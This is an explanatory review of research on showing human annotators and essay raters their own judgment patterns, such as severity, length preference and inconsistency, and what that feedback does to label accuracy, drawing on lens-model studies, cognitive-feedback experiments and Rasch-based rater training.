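# Showing annotators their own judgment patterns and what it does to the quality of their labels

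## What a judgment pattern is and how label quality is measured

Annotators, also called raters, label data so that a computer model can learn from it. A label is a single judgment, such as a category like "offensive", a score out of 100, or a choice between two answers. Raters have habits in how they judge. For example, some score essays lower than their colleagues would, some favor the longer answer, and some are more confident than their results warrant. An employer who keeps records of the labels can identify these habits and show them to the rater. It is an open question how this affects the rater's later labels, which may become more accurate, contain new kinds of errors, or move closer to other raters' labels.

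### Who labels, and where the labels go

In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course for survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) sort labellers into four groups: crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online; domain experts, such as doctors and lawyers; researchers and their students; and AI models. Crowdworkers are quick and cheap but vary in quality, while experts are expensive and hard to find. Beck (2023) warns in *Quality aspects of annotated data*, a research review, that people who assume expert labels are the gold standard can rely on them too much. Better-paid labelling work now attracts many professionals. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes corporate staff facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees among them. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site,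 the training-data company Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

Developers train a simple classifier by adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer process for chatbots, with three stages. First, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Next, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those choices. Developers then tune the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters' recorded choices are called preference data, and "human feedback" is the general term for labels used to train an AI model.

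The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, gives in this form:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a rater picks A, and a one-point lead for A means a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices, so the scores can reflect raters' common habits as well as their good judgment.

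### Pattern feedback and its neighbours

Pattern feedback summarises a rater's own past labels. For example, a rater who picked the longer of two AI answers in 26 of 40 pairs might be told, "You chose the longer answer in 65% of pairs." Item feedback says whether one label was right, as when a supervisor tells the rater that the experts preferred the other answer in pair 12. An instruction ("ignore length, and pick the answer with fewer factual errors") explains the task and doesn't depend on the rater's past labels. A general warning ("people tend to favour long answers") describes raters at large, so each rater can assume it applies to someone else. Comparison with colleagues adds their rate to the rater's own ("the other raters chose the longer answer in 54% of pairs"). This implies a target, although the colleagues may be wrong too.

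Labelling programmes often combine instructions, tests and monitoring. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) reports that raters for Microsoft's search engine Bing had to read tens of pages of guidelines and pass a qualifying test, after which auditors kept comparing the raters' scores with those of peers and specialists. If labels improve under such a programme, it is hard to tell which part caused the improvement.

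Pattern feedback is also cheaper than item feedback, because an employer can compute the 65% without knowing which answer was better in any pair. For the same reason, the figure alone doesn't show whether the rater has anything to correct.

### Which patterns an employer can show

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split a label into parts, and the split shows where a pattern sits. In their basic model the label that rater i gives to item j on occasion t is

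Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

where μ_j is the true value, β_j the error that a difficult item draws from everyone, ρ_i the rater's stable tendency, and σ_ijt passing noise from things like tiredness. Pattern feedback is an attempt to estimate ρ_i and hand it to the rater.

The simplest judgment pattern is severity, a tendency to score the same work lower than other raters would. Leniency is the opposite. When raters choose categories instead of scores, a similar tendency appears in how often they choose each category. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) looks at four raters who judged whether one sentence follows from another. One rater chose "neutral" more often than the others and "entailment" less often, while another chose "contradiction" more often than the others. Confidence can also be measured as a pattern if raters state how sure they are and someone checks how often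 they are right.

Raters' choices can also vary with features of the answers, such as format and length. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven preference datasets for features that predict which answer raters choose. In a dataset that identified individual raters, most disliked answers in paragraphs and preferred bulleted lists, but an estimated 18% leaned the other way. These are correlations, and the researchers do not claim that format caused the choices. Length is the feature people suspect most often, and how much it matters seems to depend on the material. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that in comparisons of clinical answers, the preferred answers were systematically longer even when they were no safer. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940,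 a difference of less than 2%.

A gap between groups is a difference in how a rater treats different kinds of people or texts. For example, it can be measured as the share of posts in one dialect that the rater flags as toxic minus the share in another. Beck's review cites work in which conservative raters, compared with others, labeled African American English toxic more often and flagged racist language less often.

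The last pattern is inconsistency on repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

### Measures of label quality

Accuracy is the share of labels that match a standard, or for scores, the typical distance from it. The standard may be a known answer, an expert score or a later outcome. Preference data often lacks one, since no answer key exists for which of two poems is better. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) created a standard by having an AI model write legal documents at three levels of quality, then asked 51 practising lawyers to judge them. In direct comparisons, the lawyers chose the higher-quality document 66.9% of the time. But the better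 documents also tended to be longer, so the researchers reversed which document was longer and collected 300 more comparisons. Assuming that extra length helps a document as much as shortness hurts it, they estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. This need not be bias, since good legal work may require more space. But when better documents tend to be longer, a rater who merely likes long documents can be about as accurate as a careful reader.

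Whether raters seem to have patterns at all can depend on the standard used to judge their labels. Chew and colleagues analysed four raters' labels on 500 items. When an error was defined as a departure from the consensus, the raters differed modestly (a standard deviation of 0.30 on the log-odds scale) and the items differed more (0.74). When it was defined as a label that the rater rejected on review two months later, the raters differed a great deal (1.19) and the items hardly at all (0.05).

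Agreement between raters is the share of items on which two people give the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance. It is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. Two raters who each call 90% of texts harmless will agree on 82% of them by chance, so an observed agreement of 88% gives a kappa of only 0.33. The four raters in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* had kappas between 0.31 and 0.41.

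A rater's consistency, or self-agreement, is how often they give the same label to the same or an equivalent item. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items in each of four language tasks, then label the same items again two weeks later. Earlier raters had disagreed on these items. The crowdworkers matched one another 66.7% of the time and matched themselves 74.2% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar figure for comparisons of AI answers. Ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and picked the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

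Inconsistency limits how accurate a rater can be. In Abercrombie and colleagues' study, raters judging whether texts were offensive gave the same label the second time in 74.4% of cases. If the second label is an independent draw with the same odds as the first, raters this consistent can be right at most about 85% of the time. Consistent raters can still be inaccurate. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the employer meant something else, can give the same wrong label every time.

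Abercrombie and colleagues also proposed considering agreement between raters together with each rater's consistency when labelling the same item again. If raters disagree with each other but repeat their own labels, they probably hold different views. If they also change their own labels, the item is ambiguous or they are working carelessly. The idea is sensible, but their own check did not support it. Two researchers sorted the items by hand into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, and the agreement figures barely differed between the groups.

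Calibration is the match between a rater's stated confidence and the share of their labels that are right. If a rater marks 50 labels "90% sure" and 35 of them are right, the rater is overconfident by 20 points. A rater who says "60% sure" and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has mediocre accuracy.

Agreement among raters can rise while their accuracy falls. Suppose three raters compare the same ten pairs of answers, and an answer key exists. The first rater is wrong on pairs 1 and 2, the second on pairs 3 and 4, and the third on pairs 5 and 6, so each is 80% accurate and any two of them agree on six pairs. Then all three adopt the rule "pick the longer answer". If the longer answer is better in six of the ten pairs, the raters now agree on all ten, but their accuracy falls to 60%.

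| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each rater | 80% | 60% |
| Agreement between any two raters | 60% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 100% | 60% |

Consistency would also be perfect, because a fixed rule gives the same result every time. An employer who measured only the two kinds of agreement would think the team was doing well. Yang and colleagues warn that raters may converge on surface cues that have little to do with quality.

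### Improvement, distortion and convergence

Improvement means that raters' accuracy against a standard rises on new items, and rises more than that of similar raters who received no feedback. Distortion means that errors appear where labels used to be right, or that errors change direction, as when a rater who favoured long answers begins to reject long answers that are better. Overcorrection produces this kind of distortion when a rater changes labels by more than the error, or changes them where there was no error, since a pattern is not in itself a mistake. Convergence means that raters' labels become more alike, so that agreement between them rises or the spread of their average scores shrinks, whatever happens to accuracy.

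The outcomes can occur together, and a total can hide some of them. Suppose a rater labels 70 of 100 items correctly, then after feedback corrects 12 wrong labels and changes 7 right ones to wrong. Accuracy rises to 75%, but a study that reports only the total will miss the seven new errors. To count such errors, researchers need the rater to label some items both before and after feedback. They also need a comparison group that gets no feedback, because labels can change without it. In Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment, about a quarter of the labels changed over two weeks without any feedback.

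### A pattern is an estimate

The rater who chose the longer answer in 26 of 40 pairs did so 65% of the time, but their underlying tendency could be weaker or stronger. For a share p of n labels, the standard error (roughly, how far the recorded share typically lies from the underlying one) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For this rater, it is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 40), or about 7.5 percentage points. Two standard errors either way give a range of roughly 50% to 80%, so the rater could have almost no length preference or could tend to pick the longer answer four times in five. With ten times as many labels, 260 longer answers out of 400 pairs, the standard error drops to 2.4 points and the range narrows only about threefold, to roughly 60% to 70%.

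Luck matters more when an employer screens many people. Of 100 raters who are indifferent to length, about four will pick the longer answer in at least 65% of 40 pairs. An employer that notified everyone above that line would be telling those four about a habit they do not have. Gaps between groups are even less reliable, because each of the two rates has its own error. If a rater flags 12 of 20 posts in one dialect and 8 of 20 in another, the gap is 20 points and its standard error is about 15 points.

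Even these ranges are too narrow if the labels come from a few sittings, because a severity figure from one late shift may reflect the shift more than the rater. Thomas and colleagues found that scores at Bing were almost 2 points above average (out of 100) at 2 p.m. and well below average between 2 and 6 a.m. Raters whose first label in a session was "perfect" used that label 47% more than usual for the rest of the session.

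One remedy is to pull each estimate toward the group average, more strongly for raters with few labels. Movva and colleagues did this when they fitted individual weights from 16 or fewer conversations per rater. *Skewed Score* (2025) describes a similar model for length preference, with an average effect and a separate effect for each grader, but illustrates it with AI graders and simulated data.

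### Regression to the mean

The same arithmetic can mislead anyone who tests pattern feedback. Experimenters and employers tend to choose the raters with the most extreme figures, which are extreme partly by chance. Because of regression to the mean, these raters' next batch of labels will on average be closer to the group's, even without feedback.

The size of regression to the mean depends on reliability, which Chew and colleagues, following classical test theory, define as the proportion of the variation in observed scores that comes from true differences. A rater's expected next score is the group average plus reliability times the distance between the rater's first score and that average. Suppose raters as a group choose the longer answer in 55% of pairs, and their true tendencies vary around this with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 40 pairs per rater, reliability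 is about 0.3, so a rater who first chose the longer answer 65% of the time should choose it about 58% of the time in the next round. That would look like a seven-point improvement even without any treatment. With 400 pairs per rater, reliability is about 0.8 and the expected figure is 63%.

A before-and-after comparison of extreme raters therefore cannot show that feedback worked. For a fair test, researchers can pick the extreme raters, give feedback to a random half and compare the two halves on later labels. Both halves regress toward the mean by the same amount on average, so a difference between them beyond chance comes from the feedback. If researchers can't withhold feedback, they can select raters using one batch of labels and measure the baseline on a new batch, collected before anyone sees feedback. This removes most of the regression, but not the effects of practice or of a change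 in the material.

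## Describing a rater's judgment compared with explaining the task

Psychologists ran randomised tests of this kind decades before people rated chatbot responses. They told some people how they had been judging, told others how the task worked, and compared both groups with people who received no feedback. Much of this research uses the lens model, a description of judgment that Egon Brunswik developed in the mid-twentieth century. The model helps explain why describing people's judgment improved their accuracy less than explaining the task did.

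### Judgment as a weighting of cues

People often judge things they can't observe directly, so they rely on cues. A doctor infers an illness from symptoms, and a rater who scores a chatbot's answers may go by tone, length and the facts they can check. The lens model treats both the rater's scores and the standard those scores are compared with as weighted sums of the same cues, plus error. Researchers find the weights by regression, a statistical method which picks the weights that best predict an outcome. They fit one regression to the rater's scores to see how much each cue counts for the rater, and another to the standard to see how much each cue should count.

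Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled five decades of lens model research. They relate these weights to accuracy with an equation that dates from 1964:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

- r is accuracy, the correlation between the rater's judgments and the standard.
- Re is predictability, the correlation between the standard and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts it.
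- Rs is consistency, the correlation between the rater's judgments and the weighted sum that best predicts them.
- G is matching, the correlation between those two weighted sums.
- C is the correlation between the two errors, meaning the parts of the standard and of the judgments that the weighted sums miss. It is above zero when raters pick up something real that the researchers' list of cues leaves out, or use the cues in a valid way that a weighted sum can't capture.

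Suppose experts score answers purely on correctness, while a rater gives length three-quarters as much weight as correctness. If the two cues are unrelated and on the same scale, G is 4/√(4² + 3²), or 0.8. If Re is 0.8, Rs is 0.7 and the residual term (the part with C) is zero, accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.45. If the rater keeps the same weights but applies them more consistently, so that Rs rises to 0.9, accuracy rises to 0.58. If the rater instead stops counting length but remains as inconsistent as before, G rises to 1 and accuracy to 0.56. In this example, becoming more consistent improves accuracy slightly more than eliminating the bias does.

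The residual term matters for raters who know things that the list of cues omits. With C at 0.2, it raises accuracy from 0.45 to about 0.53. Becoming more consistent raises this rater's accuracy further, to 0.63 if they keep using the extra knowledge but only to 0.58 if they do so by ignoring everything that isn't on the list. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, so experts probably have more to lose from following a simple rule.

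In the lens model, consistency (Rs) measures how closely a weighted sum fits the rater's judgments, which is not quite the same as whether the rater gives an item the same label twice. A rater who follows a strict but more complicated rule, such as failing any answer with a factual error and ranking the rest by clarity, will seem inconsistent. The equation also does not measure severity, because r is a correlation. A rater who scores every essay ten points too low has the same r as one who gives every essay the right score.

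Across 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, Karelaia and Hogarth found an average accuracy of 0.55, with predictability at 0.79, matching at 0.81 and consistency at 0.80. (The 2008 journal version covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks.) Matching averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more than three, as most labelling tasks have. The researchers also calculated that people's accuracy would average 0.64, rather than 0.55, if they applied their own weights with perfect consistency. This may overstate the gap, because the researchers estimated and assessed the weights using the same judgments. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* adds that earlier reviews failed to correct properly for measurement error, which tends to make correlations look weaker than they are.

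### Which part feedback could change

Feedback to raters can't change Re if the raters still see the same cues. To raise it, an employer would have to provide better cues, such as access to the sources that an answer cites. Information about the task can raise G, because raters learn which weights match the standard. It may also raise Rs, because raters can follow a stated rule more easily than a hunch.

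Pattern feedback describes the rater's own weights or consistency. A rater might respond by following their usual rule more closely, which would raise Rs. But to raise G, the rater needs to know which of their weights are wrong, and the feedback doesn't include that.

Item feedback can even reduce consistency. Durbin's (1991) master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Reducing the Effect of Irrelevant Information with Cognitive Feedback*, reviews the reasons. When the standard is partly unpredictable, a sound rule sometimes gives a wrong answer. People who learn of the error may abandon the rule, and after repeated errors they may start guessing.

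In Durbin's experiment, sixty people rated job candidates from 1 to 9 using three scores, trying to match a committee's ratings. Half could call up a bar showing how much weight they had given each score, a similar bar for the committee, and the rating their own rule implied for each candidate. They did better on accuracy, matching and consistency than people who could see only the committee's ratings. But they could see the committee's weights as well as their own, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

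The way the bars present the weights can also change how a participant's judgment looks. Durbin squared the regression weights before converting them to percentages, so weights of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2 appeared as roughly 20%, 75% and 5%. Without the squaring, they would have appeared as 29%, 57% and 14%, and the participant would have seemed to rely much less on one score.

### How well people know their own weights

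If people already know how much weight they give each factor, showing them a chart of those weights adds little. To test whether they know, researchers estimate the weights from a person's choices and compare them with the weights the person states. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that both are attempts to recover the person's rule, one by statistics and one by asking. A mismatch may therefore come from a poor statistical model, an awkward questionnaire, or poor self-knowledge.

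Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people knew more about how they made choices than most specialists expected. Each American participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, with nine features for each option, then reported how much each feature had counted. The correlation between a person's stated weights and the weights estimated from their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes, and 0.57 with films. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. A group of 147 decision scientists, given a description of the homes experiments, predicted an average of 0.44.

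Other participants looked through one person's choices and tried to infer the weights, with a bonus for accuracy. Their correlations were lower than the chooser's own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their own judgment that an outsider can't learn from their choices. But the researchers had told the choosers to pay attention to how they chose, which few raters do in ordinary work. Self-knowledge also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Questionnaires about introspection did not predict who had it, so an employer probably can't find the raters who need feedback by asking how well they know themselves.

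In the same experiments, only 40% of participants fitted the standard model, in which people give each feature a graded weight and add up the results. The others used shortcuts, so a feedback report with weights computed from that model could misdescribe how they judged.

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, came to a less favourable conclusion. In their first experiment, participants made 14 choices, each among three imaginary high schools described by seven features. Across four experiments, the average correlation between stated and estimated weights ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. The two sets of weights predicted different choices in 16% to 21% of cases. In the first experiment, simulated participants who followed the stated weights exactly had an average correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.52 for real participants. This suggests that error in the method explains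 only part of the shortfall. However, real people make mistakes when applying their weights, so 0.79 is a demanding benchmark.

The two sets of correlations also measure different things. Morris and colleagues compared features within each person, so participants could do well by knowing that the kitchen had mattered more to them than the traffic. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on each feature, so self-knowledge looked good only if the people who claimed to care most about graduation rates actually gave them more weight than others did.

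A student thesis by Farber (2026) found even less self-knowledge in choices between foods. Only 12.9% of 471 participants gave their top ranking to the feature that seemed to matter most in their choices, compared with the 11% expected from guessing among the nine features. But each person made only 27 choices, which is probably too few to identify that feature reliably.

This evidence suggests that many people, though not all, would learn something from seeing how much weight they give each factor. The choices were about homes, films, schools and food, so the findings may not extend to bias against social groups, which people may be less able or willing to see in themselves.

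Better self-knowledge doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. In an experiment by Dan N. Stone, feedback on people's decision process gave them more insight into that process, but feedback on outcomes led to more accurate choices.

### Information about the task, the judge and the fit between them

Psychologists use the term "cognitive feedback" for information about how judgments relate to cues. In a 1989 review, Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor divided it into three components. Task information describes how the cues relate to the standard ("expert scores depend on correctness and hardly at all on length"). Cognitive information, more clearly called information about the judge, describes how the judge uses the cues ("you give length three-quarters as much weight as correctness"). This component is the closest to pattern feedback. Functional validity information describes how well the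 judge fits the task ("your scores correlate with the experts' at 0.45").

The review suggested that task information caused the improvements in earlier experiments. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992) tested this directly in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*. They randomly assigned 133 undergraduates to five conditions: task information only, information about the judge only, both, both plus functional validity information, or no feedback. The students used several cues to predict how many games major league baseball teams won. A week later, they received the feedback for their condition and did the task again.

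Students who received task information, alone or with other components, made predictions that followed the actual numbers of wins more closely and were more accurate than those of students who received no feedback. Students who received only information about their own judgment did no better than the no-feedback group on any measure. Adding this information to task information brought no further gain, and neither did combining all three components. Students' opinions of the feedback, including how understandable and helpful they found it, did not differ between conditions. An employer who relied on raters' opinions could therefore keep paying for feedback that has no effect.

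Each group had only about 27 students. A simple comparison of two groups this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from information about the judge, but it could have missed a modest one.

Balzer, Hammer and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, repeated the baseball task with 323 students and tested whether the presentation of feedback made a difference. Students saw their feedback either as numbers and text or as graphs, and some received a more elaborate version. Neither change had much effect, and students again needed task information to improve. A better chart would therefore probably not have made the feedback about the judge useful in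 the earlier experiment. But every student in the second experiment received some kind of feedback, so its results cannot be used to compare feedback about the judge with no feedback.

Karelaia and Hogarth's pooled data also suggest, although less clearly, that information about the task helps more than information about the judge, which is all they mean by "cognitive feedback". They looked at how much G × Rs, the part of accuracy that depends on the person, rose between the first and last rounds of practice. The average gain was 0.35 in tasks with task information, 0.25 in those with information about the judge and 0.28 in those with no feedback. But people in the tasks with task information started lower, at 0.35 compared with 0.48 and 0.49, so they had more room to improve, and more regression to the mean would be expected.

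After adjusting for starting levels and other differences, Karelaia and Hogarth estimated that task information added about 0.1 to the gain in G × Rs. They found no evidence that information about the judge added anything. The effect of task information on accuracy itself was not statistically significant, even after adjustment. Their pool of studies includes the 1992 baseball experiment, so it doesn't provide fully independent support.

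### When describing the judge did help

Youmans and Stone (2005), in *To thy own self be true*, found a different result from the combination. Their participants estimated the incomes of respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Some of the judgments involved dilution, in which irrelevant details weaken the influence of useful ones. Participants then received feedback and repeated the judgments.

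Youmans and Stone measured accuracy with a method based on mean squared error, the average squared gap between an estimate and the truth. It can be broken down as follows, where s_j and s_t are the standard deviations of the judgments and of the true values:

MSE = (difference in means)² + (s_j − s_t)² + 2 × s_j × s_t × (1 − r)

The difference in means measures a tendency to guess too high or too low, which a correlation does not. The r in the last term is the accuracy from the lens equation, so researchers can break it down into matching, predictability and consistency. For a given positive r, the error is smallest when s_j equals r × s_t, so the estimates should vary less than the true values. People whose estimates vary too widely can therefore become more accurate by making them less extreme, without understanding the cues any better.

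In the income experiment, task information made participants more accurate mainly because their estimates varied less and they applied their rules more consistently. Information about the judge had little effect on its own, as in the baseball experiment, but accuracy improved most when participants received both kinds of information.

Measurement may be one reason for the difference, since mean squared error reflects changes in spread and average level that a correlation would miss. But Balzer and colleagues also measured the predictions' accuracy directly and still found no extra benefit from the combination, so measurement is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

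The tasks may matter more. Most adults have long-standing beliefs about who earns what. Someone who learns that a detail has no bearing on income may agree without realising that it has been influencing their estimates. Seeing their own weights beside the correct ones would reveal this. A student predicting baseball wins may have had fewer such habits and could simply adopt the weights in the task information. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tested it. The groups in the baseball experiment were small, so the difference could also be partly due to chance.

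### The argument for showing raters their patterns

The argument that raters will judge better once they see their own patterns has several premises:

1. The rater has a stable pattern, and the feedback describes it accurately.
2. The rater does not already know about the pattern.
3. The pattern makes the rater's labels less accurate.
4. After seeing the pattern, the rater can tell which way to change and by how much.
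5. The rater can make this change on new items without becoming less consistent.
6. Therefore, the rater's later labels will be more accurate.

The experiments mainly undermine premise 4. In the baseball study, students who received task information improved, so students in general had errors to correct and were able to correct them. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the group with information about the judge was very different in these respects. What this group lacked was a target. A student who learns that one statistic accounted for half the weight in their predictions still doesn't know whether it should have been a quarter or three-quarters. (Feedback on confidence is different, because the share of answers a rater got right is itself the target for their stated confidence.)

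Premise 2 could also have been false. If the students already knew their own weights, as many of the people choosing homes did, they learned nothing new from the feedback. This would explain why the feedback didn't help even when combined with task information. It can't explain the income experiment, where the same kind of feedback did help once people also knew how the task worked.

The evidence on premise 5 is less direct. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, reviewed research on many kinds of feedback and concluded that feedback works less well as it draws attention away from the task and toward the self. In a later summary, they note that feedback improves performance on average but reduces it in more than a third of cases. A report on a rater's habits could draw attention to the self, although a chart of cue weights is less personal than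 much workplace feedback.

Premise 4 is more likely to hold when raters already have the information about the task. Suppose the instructions say that length should not count, and the feedback shows that a rater tends to favour the longer of two answers that are equally correct and clear. The rater then knows to give length no weight. This combination of instructions and feedback is close to the one that worked for Youmans and Stone.

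A rate such as "you chose the longer answer in 65% of pairs" doesn't guide a rater as an explanation of the task does. If the longer answer is better in 65% of the pairs, a rater who ignores length and makes no mistakes will choose it 65% of the time. If that rater takes the figure as a sign of bias and cuts it to 50%, at least 15 of every 100 labels will become wrong.

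## Feedback on severity and leniency in essay and speech marking

A marker who learns that they score essays half a grade below the experts knows which way to change and by how much, whereas the students in the baseball experiment who saw only their own cue weights had no such target. Pattern feedback therefore has a better chance of working on severity. The most direct tests come from language testing, the field that assesses how well people write and speak a second language. Researchers there estimate each rater's severity, give the rater a report, and check how the rater marks afterwards.

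### Telling a strict rater from a weak essay

A low average score can mean that the rater is strict or that the rater happened to get weak essays. Language testers separate the two with the many-facet Rasch model. Sundqvist, Sandlund and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Rater Training on the Assessment of L2 English Oral Proficiency*, use a version that comes down to this:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = B − D − C − F_k

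- P_k is the probability that the rater gives score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the score just below it.
- B is the student's ability.
- D is the difficulty of the task or scoring criterion.
- C is the rater's severity.
- F_k is the step threshold, meaning how hard it is to get score k instead of the score below.

All the terms on the right are in logits, the units of log-odds. If a student's ability exactly equals the difficulty plus the threshold, the log-odds with a rater of average severity (C = 0) are 0, so the student has a 50% chance of getting the higher of the two scores. With a rater whose severity is 0.5 logits, the log-odds are −0.5. The odds are e^−0.5, or about 0.61 to 1, which lowers the chance to 0.61/1.61, or 38%. Severity matters most in borderline cases. A student whose ability is 3 logits above that sum has a 95% chance with the average rater and a 92% chance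 with the strict one.

Analysts usually set the raters' average severity to zero, so each rater's severity is measured relative to their colleagues'. If the whole team is too strict by the same amount, the estimates won't show it. The raters also need to have scored some of the same work, or the model can't separate their severity from the ability of the students they scored.

The model also predicts how much a rater's scores should scatter around their expected values. Misfit is a departure from that prediction, and a common measure of it, called infit, divides the observed scatter by the predicted scatter. An infit of 1.44 means the rater's scores scatter 44% more than predicted, which suggests erratic scoring. An infit well below 1 means the scores are too predictable, as when a rater gives nearly everyone a middle grade.

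A bias term in the equation measures something narrower than overall severity, such as one rater's extra severity on grammar or toward one group of students. *Using Multifacet Rasch Analysis to Examine the Effectiveness of Rater Training* recommends using these terms to find unexpected combinations of rater and person rated, then asking the rater for the reasons. Each bias estimate uses only part of a rater's scores, so it is less certain than the estimate of overall severity.

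If a rater's severity is constant, an analyst can subtract it afterwards without giving the rater feedback. A student marked by the rater in the example gets 0.5 logits added back. When a rater compares two answers, constant severity cancels without any adjustment. Subtracting average severity doesn't fix erratic scoring, because the error changes from essay to essay. A rater who marks half the essays a grade too high and the other half a grade too low has an average severity of zero, so subtracting it changes no scores.

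Feedback can therefore do harm even when it reduces severity. A strict but consistent rater whose scores the analyst already adjusts may become less consistent while trying to be more lenient. The old adjustment will also be wrong for the new scores.

### What a rater's report contains

*Rater Feedback* (Sundqvist and Sandlund, 2024) provides a feedback template from a project with Swedish teachers who grade sixth-graders' spoken English from F to A. It begins with a table of the teacher's grades for ten pupils, next to benchmark grades from the Swedish National Agency for Education. A bar chart then ranks all the teachers' average grades from strictest to most generous, with the teacher's bar in blue. Two more charts compare how often the teacher and the group used each grade. The charts come with questions for reflection, such as whether the result matches how strict the teacher thought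 they were.

The sample table contains one teacher's real grades. With F counted as 1 and A as 6, they average 3.6, compared with 3.9 for the benchmarks. The teacher seems to be 0.3 of a grade too strict, but the true severity could easily be zero, because the gap varies from pupil to pupil and its standard error with only ten pupils is about 0.26.

Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show which grades to change. The teacher was one grade too low for five pupils, one grade too high for two, and right for three. Since grades move in whole steps, the teacher would have to raise three of the ten by one grade to remove the severity. If the teacher picked three at random, the average would match the benchmarks, but the expected number of correct grades would rise only from 3 to 3.6, and the expected distance between the teacher's grades and the benchmarks would not change. To do better, the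 teacher has to work out why the benchmark was higher for individual pupils, which is possible with the table but not with the bar chart.

### A randomised test with new raters

In *Individualized feedback to raters*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Huang (2018) observed that individual feedback had not yet been shown to improve raters' severity, consistency or bias. Huang ran an experiment to test it, and Huang and Chen (2022) later published the experiment as a journal article, *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*.

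The raters were 93 native Chinese speakers who had never marked essays before. Each scored 100 scripts by learners of Chinese. On the second day, a random third of the raters received no feedback, another group received individual feedback once, and the remaining group received it twice. All then scored 100 new scripts immediately and another 100 a week later. The group without feedback did the same amount of marking, so practice and regression to the mean can't explain the differences between groups.

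Raters in both feedback groups became less extreme in their severity or leniency than raters who received no feedback. Raters who received feedback twice also had less misfit than those who received it once. Huang's main conclusions do not include a general effect of feedback on bias toward particular scoring criteria.

Some of the improvement lasted a week. Raters who had received feedback twice kept their improvement in severity, and raters who had received it once kept their improvement in consistency. This is odd, because if a second round made the effects more durable, the raters who got it should have kept both. But with only about 30 raters in each group, a real effect could easily reach statistical significance in one group and miss it in the other. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether the effects last longer after one round or two.

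Huang also found that severity, inconsistency and bias on coherence were related to how useful raters found the feedback. But the raters answered the questionnaire after the new marking, so those who felt the marking had gone well may have credited the feedback.

The experiment is the best evidence that a report on a rater's severity can change it. It is less clear whether the scores also became more accurate. Unless analysts tie the severity scale to expert scores, a rater can reach zero on it by marking like the other raters. Workplace training to reduce leniency and similar rating errors has sometimes lowered accuracy.

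### Mixed results among working raters

Earlier results with essay raters were less consistent. According to Sundqvist and colleagues, Elder, Knoch and two colleagues reported positive outcomes from rater training in 2005, but in 2007 the same team found that raters varied considerably in how receptive they were. The 2007 study, *Evaluating rater responses to an online training program for L2 writing assessment* (Elder, Barkhuizen and colleagues), looked at raters who trained themselves online to mark undergraduates' academic writing.

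*Re-training writing raters online* (Knoch et al., 2007) compared online retraining with face-to-face retraining. Raters' severity became more similar under both, perhaps slightly more so online. Both groups had already marked consistently before retraining. Afterwards, the online group may have become a little more consistent, while the face-to-face group varied slightly more. The experiment compared two ways of delivering retraining, so it can't show how much giving raters a report on their own severity contributed to these changes.

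Sundqvist and colleagues gave the reports described above to eleven Swedish primary school teachers. The teachers graded ten pupils in June, received their reports by email, and attended a training day in August, where they heard lectures, discussed their own severity in small groups and compared new grades with the benchmarks. In September they graded ten performances, two of which they had also graded in June. The study had no comparison group, so the results reflect the whole programme and anything else that changed over the summer.

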